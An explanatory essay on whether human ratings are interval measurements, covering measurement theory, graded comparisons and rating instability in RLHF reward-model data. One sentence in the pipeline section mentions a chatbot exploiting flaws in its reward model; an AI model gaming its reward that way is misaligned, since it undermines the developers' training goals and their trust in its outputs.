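# Human ratings as interval measurements, and what happens when they are added up to train reward models

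## Ratings, types of scale and reward models

A rating is a grade that a person gives to one item on an ordered set of categories or on a slider, such as one to five stars for a hotel, 0 to 100 for a film, or "very poor" to "excellent" for a chatbot's answer. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers collect ratings and routinely average them. Developers of AI systems use ratings and related judgements to train a reward model, which predicts a single number for how good people would judge an output to be. They then train a chatbot to produce outputs that get a high number. This process uses sums and averages throughout, and whether they make sense depends on whether the numbers behave like amounts of the rater's latent value, meaning the liking or approval that lies behind the grade.

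Suppose a person grades three chatbot answers 2, 3 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the equation 2 + 3 = 5 means anything here, it is perhaps that the best answer pleases the reader exactly as much as the other two put together. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, recall that the ancient Egyptians could think only of 2 bushels of wheat plus 3 bushels of wheat, never of 2 + 3 on its own. Adding bushels corresponds to something a farmer can do, which is to tip two heaps into one and measure again. Nobody has a way to combine two likings like this. The equation also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the same five labels had been numbered 0 to 4, the same reader would have given 1, 2 and 4, and the first two grades would no longer add up to the third.

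Comparisons between gaps hold wherever the form starts counting. The gap from 3 to 5 is twice the gap from 2 to 3, and it is still twice as large on the form that starts at 0. But using these gaps to measure how much the reader likes something assumes that equal steps on the form match equal steps in liking, and nothing on the form shows that they do.

### Ratings, choices and graded comparisons

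People can rate answers one at a time or compare two of them. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a typical form for rating a single answer, on which 5 means excellent (correct, clear and notably helpful), 3 means acceptable, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. In a plain choice, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one without giving a number. In a graded comparison, the rater judges how much better one answer is than the other. On a five-point version, 1 means that A is much better, 3 means a tie, and 5 means that B is much better; an eight-point version leaves out the tie.

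The same number can mean different things on different forms. A 4 on the rating form means the answer is good, while a 4 on the five-point comparison form means B is slightly better than A, though both may be bad. Lambert points out that the winner of a comparison may be incorrect, since all the answers offered may be wrong.

Developers mostly train reward models on which answer won a comparison. When they have ratings, they often keep them as side information or turn them into choices. For example, the recipe for UltraFeedback, a popular dataset whose judgements come from AI models instead of people, pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Some early projects collected comparisons on an eight-point scale and then kept only which answer was better. Both methods discard the size of the difference before training, so a narrow win counts the same as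 a large one. The reward model still outputs a number with decimals, and later stages of training add those numbers up.

### Types of scale

Adding up feelings is an old problem. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. After years of argument, its members were still divided. One of them held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until someone defined what it means to add sensations.

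Stevens was a Harvard psychologist whose loudness scale the committee had used as its test case. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he asked which relabellings of the numbers leave a scale as useful as it was before, rather than how sensations could be added. A relabelling that keeps all the information the scale carries is an admissible transformation, and the set of admissible transformations determines the scale's type. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), inches and centimetres are equally legitimate measures of length, so Stevens wanted researchers to use only statistics that do not depend on the choice between legitimate versions of a scale.

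| Type of scale | Admissible transformations of x | Examples | A kind of claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals, Beaufort wind force | This mineral is harder than that one |
| Interval | a·x + b, with a above 0 | Celsius and Fahrenheit, calendar dates | This gap is twice that gap |
| Ratio | a·x, with a above 0 | mass, length | This stone is twice as heavy as that one |

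Stevens also had a nominal type, for numbers that serve only as names, like those on football shirts. In the transformations above, a changes the unit and b moves the zero. Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, describe the types by which choices remain free in assigning numbers. For mass, only the unit is free, while for everyday temperature both the unit and the zero point are. For a bare ordering, any strictly increasing relabelling is allowed. Interval and ratio scales are cardinal, meaning that they represent the size of differences as well as order.

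We cannot tell what type of scale a 1-to-5 rating is from the digits alone. Suppes and Zinnes insist that one must also know which relations among the measured things the numbers represent. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used widely and effectively were ordinal. *On Measurement Scales* (2022) illustrates the ordinal type with a survey question in which we do not know whether the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" equals the distance from "neutral" to "agree".

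The same article argues that the choice between ordinal and interval is too coarse. Suppose a researcher knows that the steps of a scale are unequal, but also that no step is three or more times as large as any other. She does not have an interval scale, but she can rule out many relabellings that an ordinal scale would allow, and it would be odd to make her reason as though she knew only the order. Suppes and Zinnes had already defined one type of scale between the two, the hyperordinal scale, on which a relabelling must preserve the order of the differences as well as the order of the items. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 can become 1, 2, 5 and 15, because every gap that was larger than another stays larger. Graded comparisons, taken at face value, supply this kind of information. If "much better" always marks a wider gap than "slightly better", a researcher can learn from them which gaps are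 larger than others, but not by how much.

### Which statements survive relabelling

Suppes and Zinnes turned Stevens's idea into a definition. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. (A meaningful statement can of course be false.)

Temperature shows how the test works. If three days have highs of 5, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius, the claim that the first two highs add up to more than the third is false, since 15 is less than 20. In Fahrenheit the same highs are 41, 50 and 68, and the claim is true, since 91 is more than 68. The temperatures are the same but the answer changes with the unit, so the claim is meaningless on an interval scale. The matching claim is meaningful for masses, which have a fixed zero. If two stones together outweigh a third in kilograms, they also outweigh it in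 pounds.

The claim that January was warmer on average than February compares two monthly means, J and F. If every reading x becomes a·x + b, the means become a·J + b and a·F + b. The constant b cancels in the comparison, and a positive a cannot reverse the order. The conversion therefore doesn't change whether the claim is true, even though computing a mean involves adding temperatures, which seemed forbidden earlier. Suppes and Zinnes conclude that whether addition is allowed depends on the whole statement in which it occurs, not on the type of scale alone.

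The same claim about averages fails on an ordinal scale. An early thermometer with no proper markings, for example, could show only which of two days was warmer. Suppose one town has days of 10 and 30 degrees Celsius and another has two days of 18, so the first is warmer on average, at 20 degrees. If the thermometer's tube widens towards the top, the liquid climbs less for each extra degree, and the readings might be 10 and 22 for the first town and still 18 and 18 for the second. The days stay in the same order, but the means are now 16 and 18, which makes the second town appear warmer. If the thermometer gives only the order, both sets of readings are equally valid.

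This definition also answers the committee member's complaint, at least as a general rule. Suppes and Zinnes report a stricter view on which a meaningful statement may use only mathematical operations that match known physical ones. Temperatures do not add physically, so the stricter view seems to rule out the mean temperature of January, which is a serious drawback. Under their own definition, ratings can be averaged even if two likings cannot be physically combined, provided the steps on the rating scale are equal.

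Stevens wrote that means of ordinal data are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, but he did not want to outlaw them, because they had often led to fruitful results. This is a reasonable defence of averages as a rough tool, but the size of the error still has to be determined in each case.

### From judgements to a trained chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure in which a model learns to score well on a reward model fitted to human judgements. Lambert describes it as a pipeline, and so do Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers begin with a language model that merely continues text and fine-tune it on examples until it answers questions. After that, the steps are these:

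1. People judge. The model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and people say which they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model. They usually take a language model, remove its last layer and put in one that outputs a single number, then adjust it until preferred answers tend to get the higher number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference of their scores.
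3. Developers train the chatbot against the reward. It answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying far from the starting model discourages the chatbot from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside methods that reward answers a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. It still handles style and preferences that are hard to define, where only human judgement (or an AI system's imitation of it) can supply the score.

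Lambert notes that a reward model, at best, compresses many dimensions of quality into one number. Liu and colleagues point out that choices between pairs can reveal only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves each predicted choice unchanged, so however precise a reward model's output looks, its zero is arbitrary.

### Where the numbers are added, and what that requires

Addition happens in four places, starting with one person's ratings. An annotator might grade an answer for accuracy, clarity and tone, and a developer might then add the three grades, or average all the grades the annotator gave one chatbot.

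Developers also add up ratings across people when they average the grades that several annotators give the same answer. A reward model fitted to all the annotators' choices does something similar without an explicit sum, because it has to give each answer one score regardless of who judged it.

The training objective itself sums rewards over prompts. The goal is to maximize expected reward, which is the average reward across prompts, weighted by how often each prompt comes up.

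The remaining sum adds rewards over time when a system acts repeatedly. The standard goal in reinforcement learning is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts future rewards. Liu and colleagues observe that many RLHF methods treat each prompt as a separate problem, in which case the sum has only one term.

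These totals can track latent value only if the steps within a scale are equal. Going from 2 to 3 must represent the same increase in liking as going from 4 to 5. Otherwise, a total can rise while the underlying liking falls.

Units also have to match across raters and across kinds of item. Suppose that each rater i does have equal steps, so that the rating is aᵢ·uᵢ + bᵢ, where uᵢ is the rater's latent value for the answer. When the same raters grade answers A and B, the totals differ by the sum of aᵢ·(uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)). The bᵢ cancel, so a rater who is equally generous to every answer does not affect the comparison. The aᵢ remain and act as weights. If one rater uses four steps to express a difference that a colleague would express in one, that rater has four times the colleague's influence on the result. (This assumes that two people's likings can be measured on a common scale, which is itself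 open to dispute.) Units can also differ between prompts. If scores for poems range more widely than scores for arithmetic problems merely because of how the reward model turned out, an improvement in the poems counts for more.

A common zero matters when a lenient rater grades one answer and a strict rater the other, because the bᵢ no longer cancel. It also matters when the totals have different numbers of terms. Suppose a user grades the two turns of one conversation 4 and 5, and the four turns of another 3 each. The totals are 9 and 12, so the longer conversation wins, although each of its turns was rated lower. If the same form were numbered from −2 to +2, the totals would be 3 and 0, and the shorter conversation would win. Dividing by the number of turns would make the choice of zero harmless, but the system would then be trained to maximize the average rating instead of the total. Anyone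 who trains on totals of varying length needs a meaningful zero, such as the point at which one more turn is no better than none.

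## What would make a rating an interval measurement

Whether the steps on a rating scale are equal is an empirical question about the people who use it. Suppose a rater's latent value for an answer is u, and the reporting function f turns it into the rating f(u). The rating is an interval measurement only if liking comes in amounts, so that A can beat B by twice as much as C beats D, and f is linear apart from rounding, so that equal differences in liking produce equal differences in rating. Either condition could fail, since a rater whose liking comes in amounts might report it through a nonlinear f, and a rater who can only rank answers can still fill in the same form.

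Nobody can observe u directly, so nobody can plot the rating against it. The representational theory of measurement starts from judgements that contain no numbers, such as "this is better than that". Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, divide the work into two problems. The existence problem is to find what must be true of the judgements for some assignment of numbers to represent them. The uniqueness problem is to find how much freedom is left in choosing the numbers. They present the theory partly as a reply to the physicists and philosophers who had concluded by the 1940s that psychologists could not measure anything. Luce and Suppes agree that the classical models of physical measurement mostly do not suit psychology, but they think sound measurement is still possible there.

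### Comparing differences

An interval scale represents gaps, so the natural judgement to start from is a comparison of two gaps. Let ab ≿ cd mean that a is better than b by at least as much as c is better than d, and let ab ~ cd mean that the two gaps are equal. The theory asks when there are numbers φ such that

ab ≿ cd if and only if φ(a) − φ(b) ≥ φ(c) − φ(d).

A set of items whose gaps satisfy the following axioms is called a difference structure, and for any such set the numbers exist.

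| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering of differences | ab ≿ cd or cd ≿ ab; if ab ≿ cd and cd ≿ ef, then ab ≿ ef | The rater can compare any two gaps, and the comparisons never go round in a circle |
| Sign reversal | if ab ≿ cd, then dc ≿ ba | Swapping the items within both pairs turns the comparison round |
| Concatenation | if ab ≿ a′b′ and bc ≿ b′c′, then ac ≿ a′c′ | If each of two adjoining gaps is at least as large as its counterpart, so is the whole |
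| Solvability | if ab ≿ cd ≿ aa, then some x has ax ~ cd and some y has yb ~ cd | Inside a large gap, some item marks off any smaller gap from either end |
| Archimedean condition | if a₂a₁ ~ a₃a₂ ~ … ≻ a₁a₁ and some cd exceeds every aₙa₁, the sequence is finite | No gap is so large that endless equal steps fit inside it |

Concatenation, the condition that makes gaps behave like lengths, is easy to violate. Suppose a rater reads three versions of one letter, A, B and C, and three of another, D, E and F. She calls A "better" than B and B "better" than C. She calls D only "slightly better" than E, and E only "slightly better" than F, because each time the worse version has one more small slip. When she compares the outer pairs, she calls A "better" than C but D "much better" than F, because two slips together annoy her. Her first four judgements require φ(A) − φ(B) to exceed φ(D) − φ(E), and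 φ(B) − φ(C) to exceed φ(E) − φ(F). Adding these up, φ(A) − φ(C) must exceed φ(D) − φ(F), but she said the opposite. No set of numbers can represent her judgements, although she ranks the versions consistently. Rating the six versions from 1 to 5 would not have revealed the problem.

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, proved an early theorem of this kind. Their version has eleven axioms and ignores the direction of a gap, so it needs no sign reversal. It also assumes that every two items have a midpoint, which a researcher can use to construct the scale. She chooses two items that differ and calls the gap between them 1. The midpoint divides it into two halves, further midpoints give quarters and eighths, and any other gap gets its number from how many of these small pieces fit into it. A second researcher working from the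 same judgements could choose a different starting item and a different gap to call 1, but those choices would settle everything else. Her numbers would therefore be a·x + b, where x is the first researcher's number and a is above 0, and a scale that is fixed except for changes of this form is an interval scale.

An interval measurement needs enough items in between. If we know only the order of the gaps, items at 1, 2, 4 and 8 can be relabelled 1, 2, 5 and 15, as in the earlier example. If there are also items at 3, 5, 6 and 7, the rater will judge all the neighbouring steps equal, and any relabelling must keep them equal. No finite set of different items has a midpoint between every pair, so real data never fully satisfy Suppes and Winet's midpoint axiom. Suppes and Winet expected larger sets to come closer. Narens and Luce (1976), in *The Algebra of Measurement*, ask only that axioms be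 approximately true laws or plausible conditions, even if nobody can test them.

To find out which of two gaps in liking is larger, Suppes and Winet proposed giving a housewife a toaster and a floor waxer, then letting her trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Presumably she picks the trade that gains her more. She might also say how much she would pay for each trade. She would only need to pay more for a larger gain; the amounts would not have to be proportional to liking. They also saw little reason for researchers in fields such as welfare economics to be ashamed of asking people directly about their feelings.

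For the trading experiment, Suppes and Winet also require the goods to be independent, meaning that owning one does not change the value of another. The housewife ends up with either a waffle iron and a waxer or a toaster and a blender, and without this assumption she might choose one pair because its items go well together.

Even perfect comparisons of gaps do not determine which scale to add up. If φ represents the comparisons as differences, then e^φ represents the same comparisons as ratios. On the φ scale, two answers at 0 and 2 have a total of 2, which is lower than the total of 2.2 for two answers at 1.1 each. On the e^φ scale, the totals are about 8.4 and 6.0, so the order reverses. The axioms allow either scale, so the choice depends on whether raters who say "much better" have a difference or a ratio in mind.

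### Conjoint measurement

Some economists doubt that people can compare gaps at all. Baccelli, a philosopher at Oxford, reports the usual claim that differences in utility have to be assumed from the start unless they are derived from a richer structure, such as choices under risk or over time. Additive conjoint measurement uses such a structure and needs only an ordering of items that vary in two respects.

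The physicist Norman Campbell held in 1920 that perfect measurement requires a physical process of addition. As *Fundamental Measurement* recounts, Duncan Luce and John Tukey (1964) saw that a theory of measurement could do without such a process. They asked when the order of two factors' combined effects makes it possible to measure both factors at once.

Suppose a rater ranks nine chatbot answers that differ in accuracy and clarity, from 1 for the worst to 9 for the best:

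| | Muddled | Readable | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Partly right | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Right | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so improving either accuracy or clarity while holding the other fixed always raises the rank. Can we assign a number f to each level of accuracy and a number g to each level of clarity so that the nine sums f + g have the same order as the ranks?

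The rater puts "partly right, muddled" (3) above "wrong, readable" (2), and "right, readable" (8) above "partly right, clear" (7). If the sums exist, then:

f(partly) + g(muddled) > f(wrong) + g(readable)

f(right) + g(readable) > f(partly) + g(clear)

Add the left-hand sides together, and do the same on the right. Both totals contain f(partly) and g(readable), and cancelling them leaves

f(right) + g(muddled) > f(wrong) + g(clear).

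So "right, muddled" should rank above "wrong, clear". But it ranks below it in the table (4 versus 5), so no such numbers exist. The table violates a condition called double cancellation, named for the two terms that cancel.

If we swap ranks 4 and 5, the table becomes additive. For example, f can be 0, 8 and 13 for the three levels of accuracy, and g can be 0, 6 and 10 for the three levels of clarity. Many other numbers also work for a table this small. But if solvability and an Archimedean condition also hold, f and g are unique except for a shared unit and a separate zero for each. The sum f + g is then an interval scale of liking, even though the rater only ranked answers. A researcher could plot 1-to-5 ratings against this scale to see whether they follow a straight line.

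Liking may come in amounts even if the test fails, because the two factors may not combine by addition. For instance, clarity might make wrong answers sound convincing but do little for correct ones. Passing the test does not prove that liking is a sum either, because an order that fits adding f and g also fits multiplying e^f by e^g. The choice between differences and ratios therefore comes up here as well.

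### Choosing between gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described another way to construct an interval scale in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Suppose a person ranks three outcomes as worst, middle and best. She chooses between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. We adjust p until she doesn't mind which she gets. If we assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, the middle outcome gets p.

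This works if her choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms. She must be able to rank all gambles consistently. If she ranks three of them, some mixture of the best and the worst must be as good to her as the one in between. And if she prefers one gamble to another, she must still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Each outcome can then be given a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so any utility x can be replaced by a·x + b, with the same b and the same positive a for all outcomes.

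These numbers need not be amounts of liking. Suppose that, on a true scale of liking, the worst outcome is at 0, the middle one at 49 and the best at 100. The person is cautious and chooses the gamble with the highest expected square root of liking. The square roots are 0, 7 and 10, so she is indifferent when p is 0.7, and her utilities are 0, 0.7 and 1. In utility, the step from the worst outcome to the middle one is 0.7 and the step from the middle one to the best is 0.3, although in liking the steps are nearly equal, at 49 and 51. Her choices satisfy every axiom, and they still would if she used any other increasing function instead of the square root.

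Raters judge how good an answer is, not what risk they would take to get it. Defining utility as whatever explains choices between gambles removes the objection, but treating that utility as what raters report means assuming that people weigh risks in proportion to liking. Checking this assumption requires an independent measure of liking.

Suppes and Winet raise the separate problem that choices between gambles mix utility with belief. They point out that a well-known set of betting experiments could be read as measuring utility if people accept the stated probabilities, or as measuring subjective probability if utility is proportional to money. They solve this by using a single event that the person considers exactly as likely as not. One gamble pays x if the event happens and w if it doesn't, and the other pays z or y. She should choose the second gamble when z exceeds w by more than x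 exceeds y. This sets the probability at one half, but a cautious person's answers will still reflect her caution as well as how much she likes the outcomes.

### Testing the axioms on emotions

Psychologists at the University of Greifswald have tested whether one of these axioms holds for feelings. *Metric scales for emotion measurement* (Junge and Reisenzein, 2016) describes three studies with 37, 34 and 39 students, most of them women. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* (Reisenzein and Junge, 2024) reviews this work and explains the theory behind it.

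In one study, students looked at twelve pleasant and twelve disgusting pictures. They judged all 66 pairs within each group, saying which picture was more pleasant or disgusting and by how much. The twelve options ran from "extremely more" for the left picture to "extremely more" for the right, and ties were not allowed. The other studies measured surprise and amusement at quiz facts, and relief and disappointment at the results of small lotteries. Students also rated each item on its own, using a slider from 0 to 100 or a scale from 0 to 10 that ran from "not at all" to "extremely".

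The researchers then estimated a scale for each student separately. Their model assumes that each picture evokes a feeling with an average intensity. The student senses the difference between two intensities, with random error, and picks a verbal category depending on which thresholds the difference falls between. The researchers estimated these thresholds from the data, so categories such as "much more" and "very much more" don't have to be evenly spaced.

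The researchers tested the quadruple axiom, under which ab ≿ cd implies ac ≿ bd. It must hold on any interval scale, because φ(a) − φ(b) ≥ φ(c) − φ(d) can be rearranged to φ(a) − φ(c) ≥ φ(b) − φ(d). It also implies the concatenation axiom. They used the estimated scale to find cases where ab was larger than cd, then checked whether ac was also larger than bd in the student's own answers.

The other axioms were not really tested. The axiom that differences can be ordered held automatically, because each pair received a single grade and the grades are ordered. Junge and Reisenzein regard solvability and the Archimedean condition as untestable.

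Judgements are noisy, and the researchers broke ties at random whenever two pairs received the same grade. To allow for this, they simulated a twin of each student that followed the model exactly, with the same scale values and the same amount of error. A student passed if they satisfied the quadruple axiom in more than 50 per cent of cases, the rate expected from guessing, and did not do significantly worse than their twin. The students who passed averaged 59 to 68 per cent, depending on the emotion, but even the twins averaged only 62 to 68 per cent. The last column below shows how many of the students who passed gave direct ratings that fitted a straight line.

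| Emotion | Passed the quadruple test | Of these, direct ratings also passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 97% | 44% |
| Disgust | 81% | 23% |
| Surprise | 88% | 20% |
| Amusement | 71% | 46% |
| Relief | 74% | 38% |
| Disappointment | 97% | 45% |

A pass means that a student's violations were no worse than random error would produce, which is weaker than showing that the axiom holds. In the relief study, which had few cases to test, all 39 students passed the statistical comparison, but Junge and Reisenzein reclassified the ten who had scored below 50 per cent as failures. They argue that the test was probably sensitive in the other two studies, which had hundreds of cases per student, but they did not measure how reliably it would detect a given distortion.

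The results for direct ratings are less encouraging. If the estimated scale is an interval scale, direct ratings that are also on an interval scale should form a straight line when plotted against it, apart from random error. On average, 64 per cent of the students who had passed the quadruple test gave ratings that departed from this line by more than random error could explain. Because this test had few data points, Junge and Reisenzein do not conclude that the remaining students can give interval ratings.

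Reisenzein and Junge also report an average correlation of 0.82 between the ratings and the estimated scale, and take it as evidence that the ratings were roughly linear. But correlation is a poor test of equal steps. The numbers 1 to 5 correlate at 0.98 with their squares, although the steps between the squares grow from 3 to 9.

A different form of direct rating did better. Students arranged small prints of the pictures along a metre-long ruler, moving them until they were satisfied. Of those who had passed the quadruple test, 75 per cent then passed for pleasantness and 57 per cent for disgust. Seeing all the pictures at once may have helped, but the students also did this task last, after plenty of practice.

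### Whether psychologists need such tests

The psychologist Joel Michell has long argued that whether an attribute such as ability or liking has amounts is a scientific hypothesis, and that psychologists have mostly assumed it does and designed instruments without first testing it. Reisenzein and Junge accept his idea of a quantity as a continuous attribute whose levels stand in additive relations, whether or not anyone measures it. They also say that attempts to test whether emotion ratings have equal steps are "exceedingly rare". This supports Michell's complaint about practice but does not show that the assumption is false. The Greifswald results give some reason to think it may be true, at least for feelings.

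The statistician Frederic Lord defended the opposite attitude in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). In his story, a professor sells numbers for football shirts from a machine. The first-year students complain that theirs are too low and suspect that someone has tampered with the machine. A statistician takes averages and finds that such low numbers are very unlikely to have come up by chance. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only names, so nobody may average them. The statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way wherever the numbers came from.

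Lord is right that the calculation works. The students wanted to know whether the machine had handed out the numbers fairly, which is a question about the numbers themselves. The average would not have supported a conclusion that first-year students were worse at football. Similarly, a significance test can show that one chatbot's average rating is higher than another's by more than chance would explain. Whether people liked its answers more on average is a further inference that depends on how ratings relate to liking. *On Measurement Scales* credits Michell with framing the issue this way, as a question of which inferences are valid rather than which statistics are allowed.

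Many psychometricians take the latent-variable view. They assume that an unobserved quantity exists, model how it produces people's responses, and keep the assumption as long as the model fits and predicts successfully. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, takes a similar view for one family of such models, and adds that the data may falsify the hypothesis that there is a quantity to measure.

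Reisenzein and Junge combine this view with the axioms, and describe an experiment in which the measurements had to support a theory. The theory predicts relief and disappointment from how likely an outcome seemed and how much was at stake. With a scale based on graded comparisons, the theory explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in feeling for 68 per cent of students. With direct ratings, it did so for 13 per cent of students for relief and 38 per cent for disappointment. Part of the advantage comes from precision, because the comparison-based scale drew on many more judgements. A good fit is also ambiguous, because a distorted scale can in principle make a wrong theory look right. Testing the axioms does not require a theory of what causes the feeling.

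However, nobody can verify the axioms completely. *On Measurement Scales* repeats the objection that they also apply to cases no one has observed, including some no one could observe. The article therefore suggests thinking about scale types in terms of what a researcher believes about the steps on the scale. A strict ban on averages would make sense only if she were certain that the steps were so unequal that an average told her nothing, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that certainty. Few researchers are certain that the steps are that unequal, or that they are equal.

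Reisenzein and Junge offer a psychological reason why ratings might fall between ordinal and interval measurement. In 1872 the physicist Joseph Plateau suggested that people can tell which of two sensations is stronger and whether the difference is large or small, but not the ratio of one to the other. If so, people know more than the order of their feelings, though they may not know enough to report them in equal steps.

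Even Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, the standard example of an ordinal scale, may belong in this middle region. According to *On Measurement Scales*, Mohs believed that its steps were fairly similar in size, except for the one from 9 to 10. Later measurements largely confirmed this. A researcher who knows this can put some trust in an average of readings between 1 and 9, but not in an average that includes diamond, which is rated 10.

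## Whether a rating reports a stable preference at all

The steps on Mohs's scale may be uneven, but they are steps in hardness, which is a stable property of a mineral. A rater's liking for a chatbot's answer may not be as stable. If she had no view of the answer until she was asked to rate it, there is no latent value u behind her rating, and the step from her 3 to her 4 has no size.

The first question is therefore validity, the degree to which a rating measures what people take it to measure. Whether the scale's points are evenly spaced comes second. Reliability, the degree to which a person gives the same item the same rating again, is only part of validity, because a rater can be consistent and still be rating something else. For example, in the 1950s Peryam and colleagues wrote a Food Preference Scale, nine ordered phrases of liking and dislike, to find out whether people would accept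 a food. Others renamed it the Hedonic Scale, as though it measured pleasure. Booth (2015), in *"I like it!" Preference actions separated from hedonic reactions*, concluded that a high score shows only that the taster readily accepts the product. Some of his tasters did feel a thrill of pleasure, but only from samples they strongly disliked, probably because these were intensely sweet.

### Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and measurement invariance

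Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply sixty years of research on surveys and judgement to RLHF. They begin with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, often had little to do with each other. He concluded that many of these people had no opinion to report. They may give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When surveys add a "don't know" option, the spread of answers changes substantially. In one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot greeted them and offered help. The same person rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

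A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people do not have a complete ranking of their options. For instance, they choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 per cent mortality rate. One annotator saw a chatbot decline to take sides on whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, and rated the answer 87 once and 54 another time. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive. The annotator may well care about both balance and frankness, in which case each rating reports something real. But the annotator seems to lack a fixed weighting of the two, so u has a value on each occasion, but that value changes.

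Measurement invariance is the condition that a question and its scale mean the same thing to different people or groups. It fails if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Each may rate consistently, so asking them the same question twice will not reveal the problem.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to grade 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health, using the same rubric. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 when ratings have little in common, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different approaches to their work, centred on safety, on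 keeping the person engaged, and on the person's culture.

Ghafouri and colleagues would fix a failure of invariance by rewriting the question, whereas a difference in values calls for a method that represents both sides. It can be hard to tell which of the two has occurred, as the psychiatrists' ratings show. Jafari and colleagues regard the disagreement as genuine, and they had already given the raters a detailed rubric. But a psychiatrist who thinks a good answer is above all a safe one is disagreeing about both values and the meaning of "good". Three raters are also too few for the usual statistical tests of invariance, which compare groups.

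### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talk to chatbots and rate the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looked for cases where the same person had rated two prompts with similar embeddings. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the differences.

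In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent. Of those 136, 135 had the same prompt but only 65 had the same answer. In the other 71, the rater was grading two different answers and may have been right to grade them differently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include, and it was 55 per cent in a robustness check with a wider pool of 43,933 similar pairs.

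Forty-four cases remained when the model had to match as well as the prompt and answer, and the ratings in them differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these cases by hand. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences and one to be a real but unsettled view. They attributed the other four to confusion or inattention. In one of those, a chatbot had only repeated the user's question, and the same person rated the reply 47 one time and 1 the other.

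The researchers sorted these cases more by the content of the exchange than by anything the raters revealed about themselves. They asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, and for greetings they answered no, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical ratings. They examined only inconsistent pairs, so one cannot tell from the 44 cases how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

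The rater may instead have liked the greeting equally each time while her reporting function changed. She might have given it 10 because it contained nothing useful, 50 because it was ordinary, and 100 because nothing was wrong with it. If so, clearer labels on the scale might help, whereas the only remedy for a true non-attitude is to discard the rating. We cannot tell from the ratings alone which explanation is correct.

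PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared reworded ones. They found seven pairs of similar prompts, with 673 pairs of ratings between them, of which 36 per cent differed by at least 15 points. But four of the seven pairs differ in substance. One prompt asks how a school records grades, for example, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about pupils, and a rater could reasonably find the second more harmful. The better evidence comes from the three pairs that the researchers judged to be equivalent:

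| Subject of both prompts | Mean harm rating, first wording | Mean harm rating, second wording | Raters whose two ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, while 70.8 per cent differed by no more than 15. One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

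The last two rows affect averages differently. Individual raters changed their ratings of the app, one from 93 to 12, but the changes cancelled out and the averages are almost the same. With the reactor, raters as a group found the second wording less harmful, and adding more raters would not remove the difference. Perhaps the wording misled them, or perhaps the prompts are not quite equivalent, since the first asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and because there were only three pairs, the 16.7 per cent depends a good deal on that decision.

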